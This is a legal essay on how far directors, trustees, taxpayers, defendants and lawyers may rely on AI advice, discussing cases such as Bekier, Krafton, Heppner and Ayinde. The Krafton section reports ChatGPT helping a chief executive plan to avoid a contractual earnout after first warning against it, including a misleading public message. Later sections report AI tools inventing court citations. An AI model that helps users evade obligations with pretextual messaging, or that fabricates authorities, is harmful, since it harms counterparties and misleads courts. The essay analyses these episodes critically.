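The argument about reading board papers led Lee to discuss AI. Lee wrote that the modern board pack resembles "an electronic publishing project". *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes the phrase. Lee accepted that technology might relieve some of the overload and saw nothing inherently wrong with directors getting help from AI. The judge worried, however, that directors might come to rely privately on AI summaries without a board policy governing their use. Lee observed that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and said boards should adopt formal policies instead of pretending not to notice.

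A summary does not excuse a director from understanding the papers. Lee wrote that "the use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and that the duty in section 180(1) is personal and "requires informed human judgment".

The court's remarks about AI were not necessary for the result. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) notes that AI was not central to the finding of breach. The dates support this, since the conduct in the case came before a 2022 inquiry into Star, and ChatGPT was released to the public only late that year. Such remarks are obiter, meaning that later courts may find them persuasive but need not follow them. They have already had some influence, since ASIC's chair endorsed them within a week, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website that tracks unofficial use of AI at work.

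Lee's general rules still suggest roughly how a court would treat a director who read only an AI summary. A 600-page board pack might include, on page 480, a letter in which the company's bank asks why one customer's hotel bill came to $2 million, and the summary might omit it. If a careful reader would have noticed the letter, the director cannot blame the summary, because the duty extends to what the director ought to have known. If the letter was so deep in an appendix that even a careful reader might have missed it, the director is in much the same position as Star's board.

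Better software could weaken directors' legal position. If a system found the letter and put it at the top of the summary, the director would have the knowledge that triggers the duty to inquire. Directors with good tools may also find it harder to argue that management buried bad news.

### A chief executive who followed ChatGPT's plan

In October 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds Entertainment, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. As Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explains in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue, an arrangement known as an earnout. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full payment.

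The sellers also kept operational control of the studio, including deciding when to launch a game, as long as at least one of the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, or Ted Gill, who ran the business, still worked there. Krafton could dismiss these three only for cause, which covered serious misconduct such as an intentional act of dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio was planning an August release of *Subnautica 2*, and Krafton's main forecast put the earnout at $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". On June 2 Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the three for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could expose Krafton to "lawsuit and reputation risk". Bell attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the opinion quotes it from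 a message Park sent.

ChatGPT's first answer to Kim was that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". Kim relayed this to Park and complained of "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also generated a strategy in case the negotiations failed. Krafton was to tell fans that the dispute was about quality, secure the rights to publish the game on the online store Steam and on consoles, and prepare materials for a legal defence.

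Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's website without the studio's involvement and cut off the studio's ability to publish through Steam. Its legal department, which Kim had brought in by the end of May, drafted a letter of demands to the founders. On July 1 Krafton dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

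In court Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles and had accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the executives had made them to protect the studio's work, and dishonesty under this contract required intent to deceive.

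Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with authority over the game's release. Will also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and the ruling, which moved the deadline from December 31, 2025, to September 15, 2026. The sellers may extend it by another six months. Will left damages for any lost earnout to a second phase of the case.

### What the chats proved

In this contract case, Will had to decide whether Krafton had cause to dismiss the executives and whether it had any other right to take control of the studio. The answers would have been the same if Kim had devised the plan alone or bought it from a consultant. Nobody asked the court to decide whether Kim had breached a director's duties by using ChatGPT.

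The chats mattered as evidence of motive. Krafton learned of the downloads only after it had dismissed the executives, so it had to prove that it would have dismissed them over the downloads. Will did not believe it would have. The record from June 2025, including the strategy ChatGPT had generated, showed that Krafton's real concern was to avoid paying the earnout.

Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout. Some of the content survived because Kim had described the first answer to Park and sent the later strategy to another executive. Bell adds that the outputs were not privileged, so Krafton could not withhold them as it might have withheld a lawyer's confidential advice.

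The judgment sets no general rule about how executives should use AI, though news coverage has given it a broader meaning. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that Will had noted that executives are expected to exercise "independent human judgment", but that phrase is not in the opinion. The closest judicial statement is Lee's, in *Bekier*.

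The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, quoted by Bell, suggests that the episode may illustrate the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. The evidence is mixed. ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome and broadly consistent with Park's warning, but when Kim then wanted a plan, it provided one, as human consultants often do. An AI system can give an accurate warning and then help the user ignore it, and a board that worries only about flattery would miss this risk.

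### Does the business judgment rule protect a director who adopts an AI recommendation?

Neither case involved the situation most boards are likely to worry about, in which honest directors follow an AI recommendation and the company loses money. Suppose the directors who paid $400 million for a rival had asked the AI system whether to buy the company, as well as what it was worth, and it had recommended the purchase. The decision to buy would fall under the business judgment rule, because section 141(e) and section 189 deal only with the advice.

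Under Australia's version of the business judgment rule, section 180(2) of the Corporations Act, directors must make a business judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in it, inform themselves about it to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that it is in the company's best interests. Bell notes that, under current case law, directors have to prove that they met these conditions. In Delaware, the rule is a presumption in the directors' favour, which shareholders have to rebut.

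To use the defence, a director must first have made a decision. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), the court held that this means a decision to act or not to act, "consciously made". Bekier tried to use the defence against the allegations about junkets but failed this requirement, because he had given evidence that he did not consider the matter. Bell thinks a director who blindly adopts an AI recommendation is also unlikely to have made a conscious decision.

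That argument is convincing when the software acts by default, but less so when a board votes. If a company lets an AI agent renew supply contracts unless somebody objects, and no one checks, no director has decided anything. Directors who approve a $400 million purchase after reading a one-page AI recommendation have made a conscious decision, even if they prepared for it badly. A court would probably fault them under one of the later conditions instead.

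The next condition is adequate information, which an AI system can greatly help directors obtain. In *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, without documents to support the price. An AI system can give a board a long document within minutes, but the document proves little if nobody has tested it. Directors who know that such systems can invent facts would struggle to say they reasonably believed that one unchecked output was enough for a deal of that size, though it might be enough for choosing an office cleaning contractor.

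The last condition, a rational belief, is the hardest to meet for a director who simply defers to the system. Andrew Godwin, a law professor whom Bell cites, points out that the belief has to be the director's own. The threshold is otherwise low. In *United Petroleum v Herbert Smith Freehills* (2018), the court said that a belief is rational if it rests on reasoning, even if the reasoning is unconvincing, but not if there is no arguable reasoning behind it. Bell doubts that a director can meet even this test by adopting the output of a system whose workings nobody can see.

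As with an AI valuation, though, directors can test the system's reasons without understanding how it works. If those reasons are that the rival's customers are loyal and its factories are half empty, directors can check both points and adopt the reasons as their own.

The case is harder when a director's only reason for following the system is that it is usually right. Trusting a source with a good record is a form of reasoning, and people do it with doctors and engineers. If the company had tested the system on many similar acquisitions and found that its recommendations were better than those of its own managers, the director would have an arguable basis for following it. Without such a record, the director would have little reason to rely on the recommendation.

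Even when a system has a good record, the director still has to judge its goal. Bell asks whether directors must know if a system measures the company's best interests by shareholder returns alone or also by wider environmental and social considerations. A system that maximises next year's profit might recommend buying the rival and closing its research laboratory, but the board would still have to decide whether next year's profit was the right aim.

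A director who fails one of these conditions loses the protection of section 180(2) but has not necessarily broken the law. The court then examines the decision under the ordinary duty of care, which Mallesons stresses does not demand perfection. In Delaware, a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. Directors of a Delaware company who honestly followed a poor AI recommendation would therefore face much less risk of paying damages than directors whose saved chats showed an improper motive.

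### Could directors have a duty to use AI?

Some scholars see a legal risk in ignoring AI. In a chapter quoted by Bell, Patrick O'Malley argues that the information available to boards has grown enormously since the 1980s, and that expectations under the business judgment rule have grown with it. AI can now help a board estimate the value of a takeover target, the chance that a drug will succeed or the size of a cyber risk. O'Malley predicts that courts will increasingly ask whether directors used all the AI tools that could have added value.

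Godwin takes a more moderate position in a 2023 chapter, arguing that directors broadly do owe a duty to use AI, but distinguishing degrees of machine involvement from "assisted" to "autonomous" intelligence. Godwin suggests that using AI for assistance helps support a director's rational belief in a decision, but also advises caution. Florian Möslein, whom Bell also cites, has discussed duties written specifically for directors' use of AI, which would take the matter out of the general law.

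Bell finds it curious that directors could lose the protection of the rule by adopting AI blindly, but might also lose it by failing to use AI. The two ideas are compatible, since directors already have to take legal advice on some questions but may not let the lawyer decide. Bell accepts that directors need not avoid AI, but warns that early adoption carries risks, including breaches of confidentiality and unreliable answers.

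O'Malley's version of the duty goes further than current law. Section 180(2) requires directors to inform themselves only to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, which leaves room for a considered decision not to use an AI tool. Delaware law is even more forgiving. In *Brehm*, the directors kept their protection even though nobody had done the simple arithmetic on a severance package. The same court seems unlikely to hold a board grossly negligent for not running an extra AI analysis.

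A duty to use AI is more likely to develop gradually, through the standard of the reasonable director. If nearly every competent board used AI to look for missing clauses in a target's contracts, a board that skipped this check and overlooked a termination right would have trouble defending itself. Boards had not reached that point in 2025. A PwC survey of 638 American directors, which Bell cites, found that 35% sat on boards that had incorporated AI into their oversight work. In Canadian research that AICD reports, 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of their regular strategy discussions. Individuals seem to use AI more than boards do collectively. Shadow AI Watch cites a 2025 survey of more than 500 board professionals in which 69% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, though the company behind the survey, OnBoard, sells software to boards.

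A duty to consult AI could also discourage directors from disagreeing with it. Suppose the AI system had recommended against the $400 million purchase and the board had gone ahead because it trusted the rival's managers. If the purchase then failed, the shareholders would have a written warning to show the court. Directors who feared this might follow the system against their own judgment, and the duty would then undermine the independence that Lee's remarks were meant to protect. Courts could reduce this risk by treating a recorded, reasoned disagreement with the system as good evidence that the directors had exercised judgment.

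### What "AI board members" do

An AI system cannot make the decision as a director, because Delaware and Australia both require directors to be human. Changing this would require legislation.

Companies have nevertheless kept announcing AI executives and board members. In 2022 the Hong Kong-listed company NetDragon Websoft named a virtual humanoid robot, Tang Yu, as the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed an AI adviser, Alice Ing, to its board, and International Holding Company, the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, made an AI system called Aiden Insights a board observer. None of these titles gave the AI a director's vote.

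The AI products that boards now use are mostly research assistants. Diligent, which sells software to boards, offers an "AI Board Member" that analyses current and past board papers, looks for gaps and tracks agreed actions. Lloyds Banking Group announced in April 2026 that it had deployed an AI tool in its boardroom, and Bell reports that executives mainly use it to prepare for meetings. The Australian telecoms company Telstra built a secure system for its directors, who had not previously used AI for Telstra's work. AICD's *Using AI on board papers* says Telstra specifically designed the system not to tell directors how to think.

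Martin Petrin predicts that AI will gradually replace human directors until a single program does the work of both the board and management. Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche call the belief that algorithms will do the board's core work better the "tech nirvana fallacy", because people who hold it compare a perfect imaginary machine with real, imperfect people. Their warning is fair, but it does not show that machines will stay worse. For now, the more practical risk is that an "AI board member" influences every vote without a director's duties. The human directors remain responsible for the outcome, and under Lee's approach they should agree openly on what the system may do.

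### Failing to oversee the company's own AI

Directors may also be liable for AI they never consult. A bank's board, for example, may know little about the system that approves its loans. Bell suggests that, because AI has become critical to many companies' operations, the minimum care every director owes may now include close knowledge of how the company uses it. On that view, a director who could not say which decisions the company had automated would already be at risk in Australia, where ASIC has to prove only a lack of reasonable care.

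Delaware makes it harder for shareholders to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Under a line of cases that began with *In re Caremark* (1996), shareholders must show bad faith, by proving either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting on important risks or that they knowingly ignored its warnings. According to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI as of mid-May 2026. The bank's directors would probably avoid liability there if they received regular reports on the loan system and followed up the alarming ones, even if they misunderstood some of what they read. They would face a serious risk of liability if they learned from a report that the system was unlawfully turning down qualified applicants and left it running.

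## Can trustees, pension managers and taxpayers rely on AI instead of a professional?

Trustees, pension managers and taxpayers who rely on experts have legal protections similar to those company law gives directors. Most of these rules require the adviser to be a person, and some require a licensed one, so an AI system cannot simply take the professional's place. A few depend mainly on how careful the person relying on the advice was, so someone who used an AI system carefully has a real chance of escaping liability under them.

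### Handing a trust's investments to an AI system

American trustees once had to choose a trust's investments personally. The official comment in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109* recounts that in 1959 the leading summary of trust law said a trustee could not properly delegate the "power to select investments". The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute from 1994, reversed that rule. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023) reports that all but six states have adopted the Act.

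Section 9 of the Act lets a trustee delegate any investment or management function that a prudent trustee with similar skills could properly delegate. The Rhode Island General Assembly's version, *Delegation of investment and management functions*, requires reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who takes that care is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, as the Arizona Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions; duties; limitations* makes explicit. If a carefully chosen manager loses a third of the fund, the beneficiaries have to seek compensation from the manager.

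A trustee could take all these steps with an AI system. The trustee might compare several systems' results, limit the chosen one to listed shares and bonds, and review its trades every quarter. The review might be easier than with a human manager, because software can log every trade and the data behind it.

Under section 9, an agent "owes a duty to the trust" to take reasonable care to follow the terms of the delegation. American agency law treats software as a mere instrument, which cannot owe a duty, so a trustee who lets a program trade has probably not delegated anything in the Act's sense. The trades are the trustee's own, and the trustee must defend them as prudent and cannot claim that someone else made the decisions. Careful selection and review of the program would still be good evidence of prudence, because the Act judges prudence by the circumstances at the time and not by hindsight.

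Hiring an investment firm that runs the AI system solves this problem, since a firm can be an agent. The trustee should ask about matters such as those in the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019), which requires an inquiry into the agent's experience, performance history, professional liability insurance and licensing, among other things. Test results for the system could help with the performance history, but the firm itself must hold the insurance and the licence.

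The founder of a trust can also change the rule. Greenleaf Trust points out that section 9 applies unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise. A trust deed could expressly permit automated trading. That would answer a complaint that the trustee should have picked the investments personally, but it would not give the beneficiaries anyone else to sue.

### The pension-law test for relying on an expert

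The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private-sector pension plans in the United States. To shift responsibility for investment decisions to an outside manager, a plan must appoint a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company that accepts fiduciary responsibility in writing. The courts' test for relying on an expert's advice is more open. Its best-known statement is in Judge Farris's opinion for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in *Howard v. Shay* (1996).

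Pacific Architects and Engineers, a California company, had an employee stock ownership plan that held some of its shares for its workers. In 1974 the plan bought about 40% of the company from Edward Shay, its president and chairman, at $10.67 a share. Shay and two other officers were trustees of the plan, according to the National Center for Employee Ownership's summary, *Circuit Court of Appeals Holds Trustees Cannot Simply Accept a Valuation*. When the plan closed in 1988, the company's owners bought back the plan's shares for $14.40 each.

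That price came from the accounting firm Arthur Young, which had valued the company as a whole at $83 a share. NCEO's *Howard v. Shay* explains the difference. The firm took 60% off the value of a jointly held property investment in Japan. It also cut the value of the shares by 40% because the plan's stake did not carry control, and by 50% because they were hard to sell. Those last two discounts, applied one after the other, remove 70% of a share's value. Farris noted that Arthur Young had presented no studies to support its discount on the Japanese investment. The firm had also raised that discount from 40% in May to 60% in November without explaining why.

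The appeals court ruled against the trustees, with one judge dissenting. It held that a fiduciary who relies on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that the reliance is reasonably justified in the circumstances. Fiduciaries need not become valuation experts. But in a passage quoted by the trade website ESOP Marketplace, the court said they must make "an honest, objective effort to read the valuation, understand it" and question whatever does not make sense. If they still have doubts after discussing it with the expert, a second firm should review the valuation.

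Suppose a pension plan owns a stake in an unlisted software company, and the plan's manager asks an AI system to value it. (If the company were the workers' own employer, as in *Howard*, tax law would separately require an independent appraiser.) The manager would first have to investigate the system's qualifications. In *Perez v. Bruister* (2016), another appeals court faulted trustees partly for looking too little into their human appraiser's background, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. An AI system has no career to look into, so the manager would have to judge it by its test results.

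As with a takeover valuation, the tests would have to cover the current version of the system and deals outside its training data. They should also show which kinds of companies the system misvalues. A system could be accurate on average but value companies with one dominant customer 30% too high, which would make it a poor guide if the software company had such a customer. It is an open question whether a court would accept even a good record in place of a human expert's qualifications.

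A manager can more easily prove that they supplied complete information to an AI system, because the uploaded files and the conversation show exactly what it received, but supplying complete information may be harder. A human valuer who isn't given the customer contracts will usually ask for them, whereas an AI system may produce a figure without them. The manager then has to know what a complete file contains, which is part of what people pay an expert to know.

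A test record cannot show that a manager is justified in relying on a particular valuation. Arthur Young was a large, well-known firm, and the trouble in *Howard* lay in a single report. An AI system with excellent results could likewise apply an unsupported discount to the software company. The manager would need to ask where each discount came from and check that any studies it cited exist. The manager could also run the valuation again on the same documents, which takes little effort. If the discount is 40% one day and 60% the next, the manager has found the same flaw that Farris found in Arthur Young's work. Consistent answers prove less, because a system can repeat a mistake, and a second AI system may share the first one's errors.

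Relying on even a reputable human expert may not protect a fiduciary. In *Armstrong v. LaSalle Bank* (2006), the Seventh Circuit revived a claim against a trustee that had used the valuation firm Duff & Phelps. Proskauer's *Trustees Beware, as Seventh Circuit Gives No Deference to Reliance on Experts* criticizes the court for apparently giving the trustee's reliance no weight. A court would probably not be more lenient with a manager who had only an AI valuation.

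### Tax penalties and the meaning of "advice"

An American taxpayer who underpays through negligence owes the missing tax and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Taxpayers usually show this by showing that they relied on a professional.

Judge Laro set out the standard test in *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2000). Doctors' practices had deducted contributions to employee benefit plans that went beyond the cost of term life insurance, and the Tax Court disallowed the excess. To escape a penalty by relying on an adviser, a taxpayer must show three things:

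- The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
- The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
- The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

A taxpayer can meet this test. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discusses a 2026 case in which the Tax Court excused the George family from disputed penalties because they had relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises on research tax credits. But using a professional does not guarantee success. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* describes *Ataya* (2025), in which the court upheld penalties against taxpayers who had used a return preparer.

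A chatbot fails the first part of the test because it is not a professional. Its answer may not even count as advice, which the Internal Revenue Service's penalty regulation, *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), defines as a communication setting out "the analysis or conclusion of a person, other than the taxpayer". But a company is a person in tax law, so a taxpayer could argue that the chatbot's answer is the analysis of the company behind it.

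The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) gives that argument some support. The Service, an office within the Internal Revenue Service that helps taxpayers, says accountants and tax law experts review the material behind tax-preparation companies' AI assistants. But checking general material is different from analysing one person's taxes, and the regulation requires advice to take account of all relevant facts. The two companies whose chatbots the Service discusses also told users to verify the answers.

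Taxpayers cannot always rely on advice from a person either. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer hears from a friend that a small investment has virtually eliminated the friend's tax bill. The taxpayer makes the same investment without further inquiry and has no reasonable cause for the resulting underpayment.

A taxpayer whose chatbot does not count as an adviser can still contest a penalty under the general rule, which considers all the circumstances. The most important is usually how much effort the taxpayer made to work out the correct tax. An honest misunderstanding can be enough if it was reasonable given the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education. For example, a freelance illustrator might ask a chatbot about deducting the cost of a home studio, describe the room accurately, and then read the official guidance that the answer cites. If the illustrator still gets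 the rule wrong, that effort is a decent argument against a penalty. The argument would be much weaker for a tax lawyer who made the same mistake, because of the lawyer's training and experience.

### What the tax-software cases suggest

Taxpayers have blamed software for errors on their returns for decades, mostly without success. The Tax Court usually answers with a line from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000): "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it." In *Lam* (2010), a couple using TurboTax confused capital gains and losses with ordinary income and expenses. The court accepted that the mistakes were honest but refused to treat misuse of the program as a defence. The couple had neither consulted a professional nor checked the instructions on the IRS website.

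The U.S. Tax Court has made exceptions. In *Olsen v. Comm'r*, it excused a software user from the penalty for leaving some interest income off a return because the omission was an isolated transcription error. In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), the court rejected an attempt to blame TurboTax for a wrongly claimed homebuyer's credit, but suggested in a footnote that relying on software might be reasonable if the taxpayer could prove an error in its programming or instructions.

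The reasoning in *Bunney* does not fit chatbots very well. It assumes that the user entered the wrong information, but a chatbot can receive accurate facts and still misstate the law. Such an error is closer to the faulty instructions mentioned in the *Morales* footnote. But the taxpayer would have to prove the error, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently by the time of an audit. A taxpayer who has not saved the conversation may have no evidence.

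*Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest v. Commissioner* (2025) shows how much proof the court expects. A Phoenix auction house had to report every cash payment above $10,000. It bought software after missing some reports in 2014, but in 2016 the auction house produced only 116 reports and, according to the IRS, missed 266. The penalties came to $118,140. The IRS argued that a software malfunction could never be reasonable cause for missing reports. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) explains that the court rejected this "blanket assertion".

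The IRS also argued that the duty to file was non-delegable, meaning the company stayed liable whoever did the work. It cited *United States v. Boyle* (1985), where the Supreme Court held that relying on an agent to file on time does not excuse a late return. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court distinguished *Boyle* because the auction house claimed only that its software had failed to notify it that reports were due, not that it had delegated its duty to the software.

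The company lost because it could not prove that the software had malfunctioned, or that it had installed the program correctly and trained its staff to use it. Ling, in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, notes that the company's records showed 212 forms for 2014, so the court thought the company should have realized from the fall to 116 that something was wrong.

No known decision from 2025 or 2026 settles whether relying on a chatbot can excuse a mistake on a tax return. The tax cases about AI have mostly concerned what people file in court. *Clinco* (2026), discussed in the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*, involved invented legal authorities. In the British case *Harber v HMRC* (2023), described in Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal*, a taxpayer fighting a penalty submitted summaries of nine favourable tribunal decisions that turned out to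 be fictitious.

Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, reports that, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, relying on AI tax advice that no professional has checked is unlikely to be reasonable. On its page, the Service warns people not to rely solely on AI and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns, but it does not mention penalties. Wood's view is a plausible prediction from the software cases, but not yet a rule.

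Gray Reed leaves open whether a taxpayer may rely on an accountant who uses AI. The client is probably in much the same position as directors whose bank used AI. The *Neonatology* test can apply as usual unless the client knew the accountant had merely copied a chatbot's answer.

Tax authorities may create a similar problem. In August 2025 California's Department of Tax and Fee Administration introduced a generative AI tool to help its staff answer taxpayers' questions. Hollingsworth (2025), in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, asks whether people who follow the tool's bad advice will face penalties. Because a staff member passes on the answer, the taxpayer can at least say that it came from an official. That would be harder if a chatbot answered the public directly, although penalising someone for believing the tax authority's own system would seem unfair.

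### Advice of counsel and *Heppner*

When a crime requires intent, a defendant may respond that a lawyer had approved the conduct. American courts generally expect the defendant to have told the lawyer all the important facts, asked whether the conduct was legal, received advice that it was, and followed that advice in good faith. The lawyer's approval is evidence that the defendant did not mean to break the law, but it does not make the conduct lawful.

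A chatbot's advice does not qualify for this defence because a chatbot is not a lawyer. Requiring a lawyer has some practical value, because lawyers risk losing their licences if they approve an obvious fraud, and they can testify about what the client disclosed.

A defendant could still offer an AI chat as ordinary evidence of an honest belief. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that a genuine misunderstanding of the law, even an unreasonable one, can defeat a charge of wilful wrongdoing. A saved conversation would support such a claim if the defendant described the facts fully and received a reassuring answer, but it would help the prosecution if it showed that the defendant ignored a warning.

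Prosecutors may well be able to read a person's conversations with an AI adviser. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered about 31 documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Prosecutors had charged the defendant, a company executive named Bradley Heppner, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner had used Claude to prepare reports on possible defence strategies, which his lawyers had not suggested he do. FBI agents seized the documents when they arrested him.

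Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer secret, did not cover the documents. Claude is not an attorney, which alone was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs and disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it less clear whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but noted that Claude disclaims giving any. Passing the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged.

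The documents also fell outside the work product doctrine, which shields material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. Heppner had created them on his own, and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. If the lawyers had directed the work, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have functioned like a skilled professional acting as a lawyer's agent, whose communications can be privileged.

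Other courts need not follow *Heppner*. Rakoff openly disagreed with a 2021 decision from the same district that extended work product protection to material prepared without a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product made with AI. Under Rakoff's approach, though, a defendant who consults a public chatbot is worse off than one who consults a lawyer. A lawyer's client can normally keep the conversation secret unless they choose to use the advice as a defence, while a chatbot user may have to reveal the conversation without gaining that defence.

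### Which rules depend on status and which on care

Most of the rules combine a condition about who the adviser is with conditions about what the person relying on the advice did.

| Rule | Status the adviser needs | Care the relying person must take | Can an AI system alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating a trust's investments | An agent who can owe the trust a duty | Careful selection, clear terms, periodic review | No, but a firm that uses one can |
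| Relying on an expert in pension law (*Howard*) | A qualified expert | Investigate, supply full information, read and question the result | Arguable |
| Relying on tax advice (*Neonatology*) | A competent professional | Supply accurate information and rely in good faith | No |
| Reasonable cause for a tax error in general | None | A real effort to work out the correct tax | Possibly |
| Missed information returns (*Dealers Auto*) | None | Use the software correctly, act responsibly, prove the malfunction | Possibly |
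| Advice of counsel | A lawyer | Full disclosure and good-faith reliance | No |

Better AI systems will mainly help people under the rules that depend on how much care they took. If a chatbot became more accurate than most accountants, its answers would still not count as a professional's advice under *Neonatology*, but consulting it would look more like a serious effort to get the tax right.

Whether taxpayers can rely on AI matters most to those who cannot afford an accountant. Judge Mark Holmes of the Tax Court told Bloomberg that taxpayers represent themselves in more than three-quarters of the court's cases (Bloomberg Government, *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*, 2026). Without a chatbot, some of them would realistically have to guess. Because the penalty regulation takes account of each taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education, judges can already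 treat a careful chatbot user more leniently than someone who made no effort.

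## What must lawyers, expert witnesses and doctors judge for themselves?

Clients can often rely on a professional who uses AI, because the law expects the professional to have checked the result. Lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have looked into its basis themselves. Expert witnesses must give their own opinions under oath. In some American health plans, a clinician must consider the individual patient before the insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. These duties are similar, but some breaches are much easier to discover than others.

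### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and motion. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, as far as they know after reasonable inquiry, the document has a basis in fact and law. A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry and turns out to be wrong has not broken the rule.

The leading case on who must make the inquiry is the US Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). The lawyer Ray LeFlore had sued for a client over a film script that the defendants were allegedly developing without permission. When they produced documents granting them the rights, LeFlore alleged that they had forged the client's signatures. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery and sanctioned LeFlore's firm $100,000 because counsel had not investigated the claim enough, then moved half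 of the sanction to LeFlore personally.

The US Supreme Court held that the firm owed nothing, because the rule allowed sanctions only against the lawyer who had signed. Justice Scalia wrote that a signing lawyer cannot leave the inquiry to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". He called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", and "nondelegable" here means that the lawyer must do the judging himself. The Court later applied the same duty to clients who sign a filing themselves.

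Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that firms would supervise their lawyers better if the firms could be punished too. A 1993 amendment to Rule 11 largely adopted that view. A firm is now ordinarily responsible together with the lawyer who signed, and that lawyer must still personally certify the filing.

The duty has never stopped lawyers from using other people's research, and English judges say it doesn't stop them from using AI either. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that a lawyer who uses AI has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search.

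### Invented cases in England, Italy and the United States

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his homelessness application. His trainee barrister filed grounds that cited five nonexistent cases, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. The grounds also said that the council had a duty to provide housing during the review, though the statute says only that it "may". After the council's solicitor pointed out the fake cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed them as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had instructed her sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

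Two senior judges then considered whether to take further action. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, though she said she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court. They referred her to the barristers' regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because her supervisors might also be at fault.

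She had treated the wrong citations as a labelling error, arguing that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. The High Court said this missed the point entirely. A judge takes a citation as evidence that another court has already accepted the argument. If that court never did, the judge has been misled about how much support the argument has, even if the argument is right.

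A court in Siracusa, Italy, dealt with a similar case on February 20, 2026, which the Turin bar association describes in its training slides, *Intelligenza Artificiale Trasparenza e Deontologia Forense*. In a dispute over a sublease, a lawyer answered the other side's argument about a missed deadline by citing four rulings from the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, and quoting passages from them. The judge searched that court's database and found that neither the reference numbers nor the quotations matched any published ruling.

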